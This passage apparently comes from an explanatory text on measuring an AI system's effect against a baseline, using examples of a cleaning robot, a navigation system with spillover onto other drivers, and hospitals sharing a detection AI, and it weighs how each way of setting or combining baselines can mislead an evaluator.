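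**Invariance to redescription** means the score stays the same when the outcomes are relabeled, split or converted. It rules out many of the tricks with lists and units, but a score based on a false default can still meet this condition. Suppose the evaluator takes the 1/2048 probability from records of student dormitories and applies it to a tidy family's room. The robot then wrongly scores 11 bits, whether the evaluator describes the room object by object or as a whole.

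**Estimating the baseline from a controlled trial** replaces opinion with evidence, but the estimate can be wrong if the system also affects the group that doesn't use it. Suppose every journey in a city takes 30 minutes. Half the drivers, chosen at random, get an AI navigation system that cuts their journeys to 27 minutes by sending them down side streets. This delays the other drivers, whose journeys now take 33 minutes. The trial shows a saving of six minutes per driver, but the average journey still takes 30 minutes. Comparing whole cities would avoid this error, but the estimate would be less precise because there are far fewer cities than drivers.

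Putting the baseline outside the measured party's control protects it from an agent or operator acting alone, but many parties can still shift it together. Suppose a regulator compares each hospital's tumour detection rate with the average at all the others. One hospital can do little to change that average, but if they all buy the same AI system and detection falls from 85% to 80% everywhere, each still matches its baseline and the regulator sees no harm. The regulator could detect the drop by also comparing each hospital with the earlier 85% rate.

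**Reporting several baselines** makes it harder to hide an unflattering comparison. A customer who sees both 11 bits and 0.4 bits can ask which figure applies to a household that already has a cleaner. But a list can also make bad comparisons look as reliable as good ones. In the World Bank's insurance example, the three estimated savings seem to leave it unclear whether the scheme reached its target, although only one comes from a randomized comparison.

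Averaging the results doesn't prevent gaming, because someone has to choose how to average them. With equal weights, averaging the robot's 11 and 0.4 bits gives 5.7 bits, while averaging the two default probabilities and then converting to bits gives 1.4. An evaluator who wants a high score can average the bits, or add another baseline that makes success look unlikely. It is safer to report each result separately, with the question it answers and the reasons for trusting its baseline.
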